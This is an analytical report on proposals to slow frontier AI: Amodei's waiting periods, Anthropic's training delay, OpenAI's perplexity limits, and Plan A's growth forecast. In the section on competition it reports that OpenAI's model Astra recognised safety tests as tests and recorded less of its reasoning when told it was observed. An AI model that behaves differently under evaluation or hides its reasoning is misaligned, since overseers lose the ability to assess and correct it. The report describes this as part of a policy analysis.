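On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for a US law. Companies would have to publicly disclose any serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.

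The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, a proposal quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Amodei points out that AI can play a smaller or larger part in AI research. Companies have used models for years to write code that filters data, which is fairly harmless. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds the next, without anyone understanding what has changed. Amodei thinks that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it.

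He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company that had trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control. It would give people time to study a model before it helped build the next one.

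Amodei wants limits based on capability as well as time. The government could stop a company from training or deploying a model that had reached certain thresholds if its safety and security had not improved to match. It could block internal work as well as commercial releases, but only through a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgements, because the science of assessing risk is too immature. He still wants the government to have this power, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. But the AI Futures Project would rather cap the compute companies use for capability research than make their progress depend on safety assessments.

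Companies could get around the assessments without much difficulty. Zvi notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and another for its actual decisions, and he expects less scrupulous companies to find a national requirement easy to satisfy on paper. Amodei seems to anticipate some of this, since he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed every rule.

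Some people in the industry suspect that the law would protect the companies it regulates. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video startup Argil, argues that only the largest companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, so those companies would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objects that Amodei, who says a lot about keeping AI under control, never discusses how to control the officials who could switch it off.

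Anthropic could indeed bear the cost of audits and assessments more easily than a new competitor could. The waiting period might help competitors instead. It would apply to models that are significantly more capable, so if regulators measured capability against the industry's best models, a company that was catching up could use its newest model at once while the leader had to wait. Le Pogam's concern about officials is harder to answer, because a regulator that can extend the wait "substantially" could hold back a company for almost any length of time.

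### Why he rejects a full stop

Amodei still considers a pause or a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's first reason applies only to a stop by democracies alone, which is not what most supporters of a halt propose. Zvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would not, his other two reasons have to justify continuing development. The benefits would still come after a pause, but the delay can be decisive for people who are ill now. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. The case for continuing depends mostly on the third reason,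 but Zvi finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes it or how Anthropic would notice if it were false.

Amodei hopes a year or two would be enough to reduce the risk greatly, so he can accept a slowdown that fits within the American lead over China. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than that lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate something like Plan A or Plan S. If China insisted on racing, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

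### Anthropic's delay, wait and release hold

Anthropic has taken three steps without waiting for a law. It postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. The company also now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable models, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. Finally, it paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

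Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. He wanted the new model to be better aligned and its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal it, to be better protected. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

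Outsiders cannot check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that nobody will see training begin. The company alone will decide when its safety work is good enough, and it also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. Embedded evaluators could verify some of these decisions if they had enough access.

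There is some independent reason to believe the delay is real. In the October documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there could have legal consequences. But this means the delay was not new when Amodei announced it as an example to others. Anthropic also told the same investors that its call for a slowdown did not describe its own development or release schedule.

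Customers have hardly noticed the slowdown so far. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models on 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading. The shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the second essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Competitors did not wait for Anthropic, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One of Google's managers had spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has sometimes held back. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, it paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then found that Astra recognised about half of their tests as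 tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

80,000 Hours blames competition. Each week that one company holds back, another can win its customers, investors and researchers with a better model. OpenAI has said in its safety rules since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply.

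Unlike the other two steps, the hold on releases keeps new models from the public but does not by itself prevent Anthropic from developing better ones or using them internally. It might still help the US maintain or even widen its lead over China. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies withheld new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

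### How six weeks become two or three days

In a simulation by the AI Futures Project, postponing the pretraining run by six weeks delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who published the result the day after Amodei's essay, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic postpones the training run but not the rest of its research. Amodei confirms in his notes to the essay that smaller-scale research has continued. The company's staff and existing models can therefore keep running experiments and finding better training methods during the six weeks. The large run can use whatever they have found since November when it begins in January, so the delayed model should be better than it would have been.

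Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. Suppose that this model would let the company do research 6% faster than its existing ones. Going without it for 42 days would then cost:

42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

The 6% is an illustrative figure, chosen because it gives about the same answer as the simulation. If the new model would make research 50% faster, the same delay would set progress back three weeks. So this kind of delay gains more time once AI does more of the research. The calculation also leaves out what researchers can learn only from a full-sized training run, so the real delay would be somewhat longer.

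Amodei expects the continuing research to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* explains that he calls six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead could lose half of it in six weeks. The delay is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but it gives the world very little extra time, and none if another company reaches the dangerous capabilities first.

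### How much time the waiting periods gain

A waiting period gains more time than a single delay because it applies to every new generation of models. Lifland's group estimated the effect on two of its milestones: full automation of AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

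| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. But each model arrives a little later than it would have, which delays the next, so the total delay is longer than a single wait.

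Lifland calls his assumptions generous. He assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. Under Amodei's version, a company might avoid the wait by improving its model in many steps, each too small to trigger the rule. The estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

Even on these assumptions, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by far less than the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, companies would have to wait almost six months to delay superintelligence by one year. The agency in Amodei's proposal could extend the wait that far, and the AI Futures Project's own version of the rule has companies wait nine months. Larsen and Dean expect a cap on research compute to delay superintelligence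 by about a year as well. Lifland nevertheless welcomes the 14-day wait as practice. It shows whether a company can separate the models it uses for research from its newest ones, before any company has to do so for months.

### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposed limits

On 22 November, eight days before Amodei's second essay, Pachocki suggested that companies limit capability instead of time. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which he wrote, proposes that they measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

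average loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(average loss)

Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 100%. Its losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 0, which average 0.69. Its perplexity is e^0.69, or 2, as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have an average loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

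OpenAI publishes the average loss, which it calls log-perplexity, on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The last two columns below follow from its figures.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
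| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Small improvements in prediction have coincided with very large changes in what models can do. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki does not know what will appear at a score of 0.70. He thinks AI might transform pretraining research as suddenly as it transformed mathematics, perhaps as early as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring work would probably not keep up.

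Pachocki therefore wants companies to agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other scores, and on something concrete they must achieve before any of them crosses it, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They could then set the next limit. Altman backed the idea and called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). But Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. OpenAI has therefore not yet committed to stopping at any particular point.

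### A sevenfold acceleration in pretraining

Pachocki's post included the scores of OpenAI's models since 2022. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores of the released models to calculate how fast the loss had been falling. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

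The sevenfold increase may have a more ordinary explanation than an intelligence explosion, although it looks like strong evidence for one. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply the accumulated research and unused compute in a few months. The scores fit this account, since pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If gw is right, much of the increase came from catching up and will not continue at the same rate. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

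Other measures of capability do not show the same break. In a note of 5 December, METR hypothesised that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A loss score measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas benchmark tasks often require a long chain of tokens. Toby Ord thinks the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Zvi doubts this, although OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of data.

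### Limiting capability or limiting time

When progress speeds up, a limit on capability works differently from a limit on time. At the old rate, OpenAI would have needed about 2.7 years to reduce log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70. At the new rate, it needs less than five months. If companies had agreed to stop at 0.70, they would therefore reach the limit much sooner and then have to wait until they had the required safety tools, however long that took, whereas a 60-day wait would be the same length at either rate.

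Companies can plan around a waiting period because they know when it will end. The end date does not depend on anyone's judgement of whether the safety work succeeded, but companies get no extra time if the work turns out to be hard. A capability limit is safer because it stays in force until they have solved the problem. The agreement would come under great pressure if a solution took years, though, and companies would have to choose the limit before they knew what a model at that level could do. They could use both methods, and Amodei's proposed law includes its own capability thresholds.

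A perplexity limit would also miss a large part of progress. Reasoning at length before answering makes a model far more capable but doesn't change its perplexity score. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from such reasoning and from training after pretraining, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have restricted it. This is one reason Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements.

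He also acknowledges that companies can't yet compare their scores, because they test on different texts. Many also divide text into tokens differently. If a model's losses on a passage add up to 80, its average loss is 0.80 when the passage is split into 100 tokens and 0.64 when it is split into 125 shorter ones, though the model predicts the whole passage equally well. A company could therefore keep a very capable model on the permitted side of the limit by using fewer, longer tokens.

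Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's own data, divided into tokens the same way. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies instead measure loss per byte of text, which does not depend on how they divide it. They would also need shared test data that none of them had used for training. Anthropic has not published comparable figures. Zvi thinks this may be partly because US securities law makes such disclosures risky until 14 December, while the company is in the quiet period after a stock market listing.

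On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become, according to UA.News. Companies could build superintelligence under these limits but not make it as intelligent as they could, whereas under Plan A they would stop at the level of top human experts until researchers had solved alignment. Companies would need some way to measure how far a model exceeds people. Perplexity scores don't measure this, since they show how well a model predicts a text, not how its abilities compare with a person's.

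## The forecast that GDP would double each year

The Plan A scenario slows AI down, but its economy still grows faster than any economy ever has. Growth reaches about 85% a year in 2032–33 and stays near that rate until 2039. 80,000 Hours rounded this to GDP doubling every year when it introduced its interview with Kokotajlo. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised the interview, report both growth of about 85% and a limit of one doubling a year that governments impose on purpose.

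The number comes from an economic model that the group built for the scenario. A footnote, which a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement, reports that world GDP in this model grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. The average growth factor over ten years is then:

200^(1/10) ≈ 1.70

Growth from 2030 to 2039 would average 70% a year, which is below 85% because growth takes a few years to build up. Seven years at 85%, from 2033 to 2039, would multiply output by about 74. Output would have to grow by the remaining factor of 2.7 from 2030 to 2032, an average of almost 40% a year. Unless other countries outpace the US later in the decade, the forecast therefore requires explosive growth almost as soon as the deal begins.

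The human population hardly changes in those years, so the group expects the average person's real wealth to rise about 200-fold too. World output is now roughly $14,000 per person a year, and 200 times that is nearly $3 million.

### AI as extra population

In his argument, Kokotajlo treats AI systems as additional people. Plan A halts at expert-level AI, which would do the work people do now, but faster and more cheaply, so the forecast doesn't depend on guessing what a superintelligence might invent.

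The human population grows by about 1% a year, while the artificial population grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, which Kokotajlo estimates at one or two doublings a year. At first the artificial population can only do desk jobs, and it takes on physical work as robots become available. Its growth makes little difference to the economy while it is small. Once it outnumbers people, the whole economy grows at nearly the same rate as the artificial population.

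Suppose that people supply 100 units of labour every year, that AI supplies 1 unit at the start, and that AI labour quadruples each year.

| Year | Human labour | AI labour | Total | Growth in total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | | 1% |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 100 | 16 | 116 | 12% | 14% |
| 3 | 100 | 64 | 164 | 41% | 39% |
| 4 | 100 | 256 | 356 | 117% | 72% |
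| 5 | 100 | 1,024 | 1,124 | 216% | 91% |

AI labour grows by 300% every year in this example, so nothing about AI speeds up. What changes is its share of the total:

growth in total labour = AI's share at the start of the year × AI's growth rate

Growth in the first year is 1/101 × 300%, or about 3%, which is a normal rate for the world economy. Two years later, it is 41%. If Kokotajlo is right about how AI labour multiplies, slow growth today is weak evidence against fast growth a few years from now.

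The date of the jump depends little on how much labour AI supplies at first. If AI started at only 0.1 units, the same growth would arrive about 20 months later. How fast AI labour doubles matters much more. With one doubling a year instead of two, AI labour would take 6.6 years to match human labour instead of 3.3, and growth would level off near 100% instead of 300%.

The example covers only labour, but GDP also depends on tools, buildings, energy and materials. Four times as many workers do not produce four times as much if they share the same machines. Kokotajlo's argument therefore also depends on those machines multiplying quickly.

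### How fast factories could copy themselves

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which opened a 2026 series on growth after full automation, tests this with US government data. Its author assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that every industry otherwise keeps its present methods. The question is then how quickly the existing stock of factories and machines could produce more of itself. For an economy with a single industry, the answer is:

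g = (1 − a − d) / k

Here a is the value of the materials and services used up in making a dollar's worth of output, d is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and k is the capital needed to produce a dollar's worth of output a year. If a is 40 cents, d is 6 cents and k is 90 cents, the economy can grow at a continuously compounded rate of 0.54/0.90, or 0.6, a year, which raises output by e^0.6 − 1, or 82%, in a year. These values are illustrative. The real calculation covers about 400 industries and finds the mix that can grow fastest together.

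That mix has far more mining, metalworking and machinery than today's American economy. The author adjusts for the cost of robots and computing, poorer ores, renewable power and construction delays to get the rates below, which determine the annual percentages.

| | Equipment runs at an emergency pace | Equipment never stops |
|---|---|---|
| People reinvest everything | 80% a year, doubling in 1.2 years | 159% a year, doubling in 9 months |
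| People consume part of the output | 38% a year, doubling in 2.2 years | 77% a year, doubling in 1.2 years |

The author expects a robot economy to grow at a rate somewhere between the two paces. Plan A's 85% is slightly above the highest figure that leaves room for consumption, but the economy could easily reach it if production methods also improved. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* finds that they could improve a lot without any new technology. A factory without workers needs no offices, canteens or payroll department. Cheap labour would also make some older methods that used more workers and less machinery attractive again, so a 1947 steel mill may be a better model than a modern one. With such changes, the economy could double in four to eight months if people reinvested everything.

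Other estimates also support the forecast. *The Industrial Explosion* concludes that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of growth theory, finds that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, but that automating research alone might not. That finding is consistent with Plan A, which restricts AI research for years but allows production to expand.

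The forecast's weak point is its timing, because an economy has to build up its heavy industry before it can grow this fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates how long that would take, using energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. Even if people reinvested everything, energy output could not double in the first two years after full automation. In a more realistic case, where people save half of all output and construction delays average six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

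In Plan A, AI does not match top experts until the mid-2030s. If full automation came then, these calculations would put 85% growth near the end of the decade, but the scenario has it by 2033. The gap would be smaller if less capable AI automated much of the economy first, if investors started building heavy industry before the robots were ready, or if desk work raised GDP before energy output rose. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes an early stage in which AI directs human workers, and estimates that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. But the economy at that stage does not yet have the artificial population that Kokotajlo's argument depends on, so his argument supports 85% growth in the late 2030s better than in 2033.

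### The cap on robots and chips

Growth in the scenario would be even faster if governments did not restrict it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that countries decide to do so because they fear the upheaval, though he does not count this among Plan A's core principles. They confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors monitor it much as they monitor the data centres. They also cap growth in the total production of robots and compute at fourfold a year. Companies need tradable permits, and the government collects the revenue.

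In 2032, the cap allows the US 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents of compute. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* assumes that a robot working almost around the clock replaces about four full-time employees, so 80 million robots would do the work of 320 million people, roughly twice the number now employed in the US. For desk work, the same author uses a 2020 estimate of the human brain's computing power to calculate that a server with eight H100 chips could replace about 130 workers, so 5 billion H100-equivalents would replace about 80 billion. The brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, but even the lowest resulting figure is 800 million workers.

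It may seem odd that robots and chips can quadruple in a year while GDP does not quite double. One reason is that they are only part of what an economy needs. Suppose everything else stays fixed and output rises with the number of robots and chips raised to a power b. Fourfold inputs then give 85% growth if:

4^b = 1.85, so b = ln 1.85 / ln 4 ≈ 0.44

With this value, doubling the robots and chips raises output by 36%. Diminishing returns of this size are plausible for 2032. If the US already had the equivalent of billions of office workers, adding more would raise output only slightly until the country also had more factories and power stations.

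This explanation works less well for later years, because robots would build those factories and power stations too, and output growth would gradually catch up with the fourfold yearly growth in robots and chips. But by the group's own figures, which Davidson used to criticise the plan, the world's stock of compute grows only about another hundredfold from 2033 to 2040. That is 93% a year, far slower than fourfold growth and close to the 85% growth in GDP. After 2033, the economy therefore grows at nearly the same rate as the artificial population, as Kokotajlo's argument predicts.

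The growth rate is therefore partly a political choice. The model would forecast faster growth if governments let robots and chips multiply faster, and slower growth under a stricter cap. According to the footnote on the 200-fold rise, GDP would grow more without the limits on AI and robots. At the four to eight months per doubling in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, an economy that reinvested everything would be 2.8 to 8 times as large after a year. Checking the forecast of 85% also requires predicting what governments would permit.

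One reviewer of the scenario, who endorses most of its advice, expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Dividing the permits by population would reduce China's lead in robots, while the US would object to dividing them by the number of robots each country already had. Countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. Within the US, Democrats might want a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans a loose one to increase wealth. The reviewer suggests leaving the cap out of the main deal and negotiating it a year or two later. However, the cap is also meant to stop a country from quickly rebuilding its chip factories if the deal collapses.

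The same reviewer thinks a permit would cost more than $200,000, and a rough calculation supports this. At $30 an hour, a robot working nearly all the time does about $260,000 worth of work a year, enough to earn back a $200,000 permit in about nine months. That price is more plausible if permits last only a year or if competition from robots has already pushed wages down.

### What has to be true

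The forecast depends on AI replacing almost all human work. As in AI research, any essential work that still needed people would limit total output. In the strictest case, where every kind of work must grow in step, output could rise 200-fold only if the tasks left to people account for no more than 0.5% of today's working hours. Real economies are more flexible, since customers can switch to something else when a service becomes scarce, but even a small share of remaining human work could greatly limit a 200-fold expansion.

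Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, disputes this assumption. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes a passage in which he doubts that real growth would reach 50% in 2032. He thinks the group's economic model moves too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal and well integrated into companies, and then to machines that reproduce themselves. The group objects that he gives no argument for this. One of the plan's authors suspects that Krier does not expect AI ever to automate the whole supply chain for robots and chips, and argues that growth would be fast if it did.

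A commenter objected that people can believe in very capable AI and still doubt that it would transform the economy so quickly. The plan's author replied that critics who cite practical obstacles usually turn out to expect less capable AI. This may be true of many critics, but it doesn't answer Krier's point about time. If robots took ten years to become reliable and legal, the growth could still come, but not in the 2030s. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology. Andy Masley, an early reviewer of Plan A whom Zvi quotes, also lists near-complete substitution among the scenario's main assumptions. He says he has no idea whether it is true but found it hard to fault the conclusions that follow from it.

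The forecast requires robots to become capable as well as numerous. If they stayed clumsy, AIs could do only desk jobs, and people would have to do the physical work of building everything else. The price of robots is a smaller problem. Humanoid robots currently cost a few hundred thousand dollars, while *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* assumes mass production will lower the price to $30,000. But even if both robots and computing cost ten times as much as assumed, the automated economy could still double in just over two years.

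The scenario's number of robots is also ambitious. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged, and that production of mature robot types has doubled every 10 to 16 months. If production started in that range and grew at that rate, the world would make between about 28 million and 130 million humanoid robots from 2030 to 2032. The US alone has 80 million in the scenario, so it would need most of the world's output even near the top of this range. If factories didn't make that many, the cap would have no effect in 2032 and the permits would be worth little.

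The supply of chips, energy and materials also has to grow fast enough. A data centre uses about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, so 5 billion H100s would use 7.5 terawatts, about 15 times as much electricity as the US now generates. Newer chips do more work per watt, but even if the chips of 2032 were ten times as efficient, they would need about one and a half times current US generation. Supplying that much within a few years would be difficult if the first doubling of energy output takes four or five years even after full automation.

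One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argued that advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they could become the main limit on growth, perhaps after several doublings. The author replied that these factories are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could build many more of them at once. But he had not studied chip-making separately, and his data may have counted it as part of a larger industry. If chips did become the limit, the artificial population would grow more slowly and the jump in growth would come later.

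Raw materials would probably matter less at first. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil, so producers would have to switch to other energy sources, which need more capital. Copper is scarcer than iron or aluminium. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would mean mining about as much copper as people have mined so far. In a tenfold larger economy, total copper extraction would exceed 5 billion tonnes, close to estimates of all the copper in the ground, though manufacturers could replace much of it with aluminium. The series does not estimate mineral costs beyond a tenfold expansion, and Plan A's economy would pass that size in 2035 if it followed the path calculated above. GDP can grow faster than material use, but in a 200-fold increase, much of the value would have to come from things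 other than metal and concrete.

Growth this fast also requires demand for the output. A commenter asked who would buy a new car every other day. Others replied that governments could spend without limit on an arms race, and that owners of automated factories could keep building more of them whether or not consumers wanted anything. The commenter answered that neither sounds like a normal continuation of today's economy. Plan A partly addresses the problem because its dividend gives people money to spend after they lose their wages, but it can't make them want 200 times as much. If people preferred more leisure or goods that only people can make, investors would have less reason to build factories, and growth would slow even if the robots worked perfectly.

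Finally, governments would have to remove most other obstacles to building. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes no delays at all for permits and approvals. Delays do more damage in a fast-growing economy, because materials that sit on an unfinished site could have been producing more capital elsewhere. If capital could grow at a rate r without delay, and new capital takes L years to become useful, the actual rate g satisfies:

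g = r × e^(−gL)

With r at 0.8, an economy without delays would grow by 123% a year. A six-month delay reduces this to 81%, and a two-year delay to 46%. Ordinary planning rules could cause such delays and so cut growth by more than half, even if nobody intended them to restrict AI. Plan A would also keep AI-run industry inside special zones, which would speed growth if building there were easier than elsewhere, but slow it if suitable land or power ran short.

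### Jobs and the dividend

In the scenario, only 8% of the whole US population has paid work by 2036–37, compared with about half today. Kokotajlo expects people to keep some jobs because customers value having a person do the work, as they do with handmade objects.

Fast growth would not necessarily put people out of work. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* finds that full automation would shrink workers' share of income, but that wages could fall, or could rise because total income would be so much larger. Krier has shared a model in which comparative advantage keeps people employed even alongside superintelligence, because AI would specialise in what it does best and leave the rest to them. The plan author who replied to him thinks this fails if AI can make much better use of the resources people need to live and work. Energy or land that supports a human worker could then produce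 far more by supporting machines.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that robots and computing could replace a worker for about 8% of their present wage. To compete at that cost, someone who now earns $30 an hour would have to accept about $2.40 an hour, or less than $5,000 for a year of full-time work.

The robot cap would lessen this effect. If a $200,000 permit lasted one year, it would add about $23 to the cost of each hour of robot work, and many people could still compete with robots for physical jobs. If it lasted ten years, it would add only $2.30. Computing also requires permits, but 5 billion H100-equivalents would still put most office jobs at risk. The scenario's 8% therefore depends on the price and terms of the permits as well as on what AI can do.

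The permits also pay for the citizens' dividend. Descriptions of the scenario disagree about its size: one puts it at $45,000 a person in 2032, while another has it start at $25,000 in 2033. The permit price is consistent with the larger figure. If all 80 million American robots needed a $200,000 permit in 2032, the government would collect:

80 million × $200,000 = $16 trillion

This is roughly $46,000 for each of about 350 million Americans. The total is about half of today's US GDP, so the government could raise it only if the economy had already grown a great deal and robots were extremely profitable. The dividend would rise quickly after that. Krier describes the scenario as giving each American $1 million a year by 2035, all from permit revenue, which he finds hard to believe.

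This arrangement ties people's incomes to the cap. If governments issued many more permits, each would be worth less, and total revenue could fall even as the economy grew faster. Voters who lived on the dividend would have a reason to keep robots scarce. They would also depend on the government to keep paying them when it no longer needed most of them as workers. Kokotajlo worries about this loss of bargaining power in general, since a government has less reason to care about citizens who contribute little to its economy or army.

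If the payments continued, people would be very well off materially. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that goods would be cheap and that anyone who wanted to could live in a new apartment built by robots. Society would change more slowly than one might expect from the growth figures, because people would still think at their usual speed while AI systems thought 100 times as fast. But he expects the period to be "very bewildering and scary", with new ideologies replacing old political factions.

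### Slower versions of the forecast

The reviewer who doubted the permit price guesses that growth would be 30% to 60% a year, even though he expects governments to impose weaker restrictions than Plan A's authors want. He therefore disagrees with them about how fast an economy with AI can grow, as well as about policy. His range overlaps with the 38% to 77% that *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives for an automated economy whose people consume part of its output. Over ten years, output would grow 14-fold at 30% a year and 110-fold at 60%, compared with 200-fold in the scenario.

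Zvi also finds the projections too optimistic, though not crazy, and thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. Its main safety measures would, since governments could inspect data centres and publish AI research however fast the economy grew. Slower growth is a bigger risk to the dividend, because AI could take over office work quickly while robots spread slowly. Many people would then lose their jobs before robot permits raised enough money to support them.

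## Epoch AI's GATE model and the conditions for explosive growth

Plan A's growth forecast of about 85% a year assumes AI that can do nearly all human work. A slowdown could hold AI below that level for years, so it matters how fast the economy would grow if AI could do only half or three quarters of all work. Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), covers the whole path from today's AI to full automation. In the model, investment pays for compute, compute makes AI more capable, and more capable AI takes over more tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute.

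An imaginary planner runs the model's economy and decides each year how much output people consume and how much goes into chips, AI research, and ordinary machines and buildings. The planner aims to make people's consumption as valuable as possible over the long run. By default, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop.

### From investment to automation

GATE measures the resources available for AI as effective compute, C:

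C = Q × S

Q is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1. If better algorithms raise S to 2, the same chips do the work of twice as many. The planner raises Q by buying chips and S by paying for research:

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ / S^φ

Here I is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant chosen so that the equation matches recent growth of about 70% a year. The exponent λ sets how much extra spending helps, and φ sets how much harder each further gain becomes. With the default values of λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32, doubling the spending speeds up progress by 10%, while each doubling of efficiency slows later progress by 20%.

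Hardware follows an equation of the same form, but a better chip design improves only chips bought afterwards. Progress in both hardware and software slows as it approaches a ceiling. Nobody knows where the software ceiling lies, and *GATE* allows anything from 50 to 100 million times today's efficiency.

Chips cost more when the planner wants many at once. If a year's purchases add a fraction x to the existing stock, the planner pays the normal price multiplied by:

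((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

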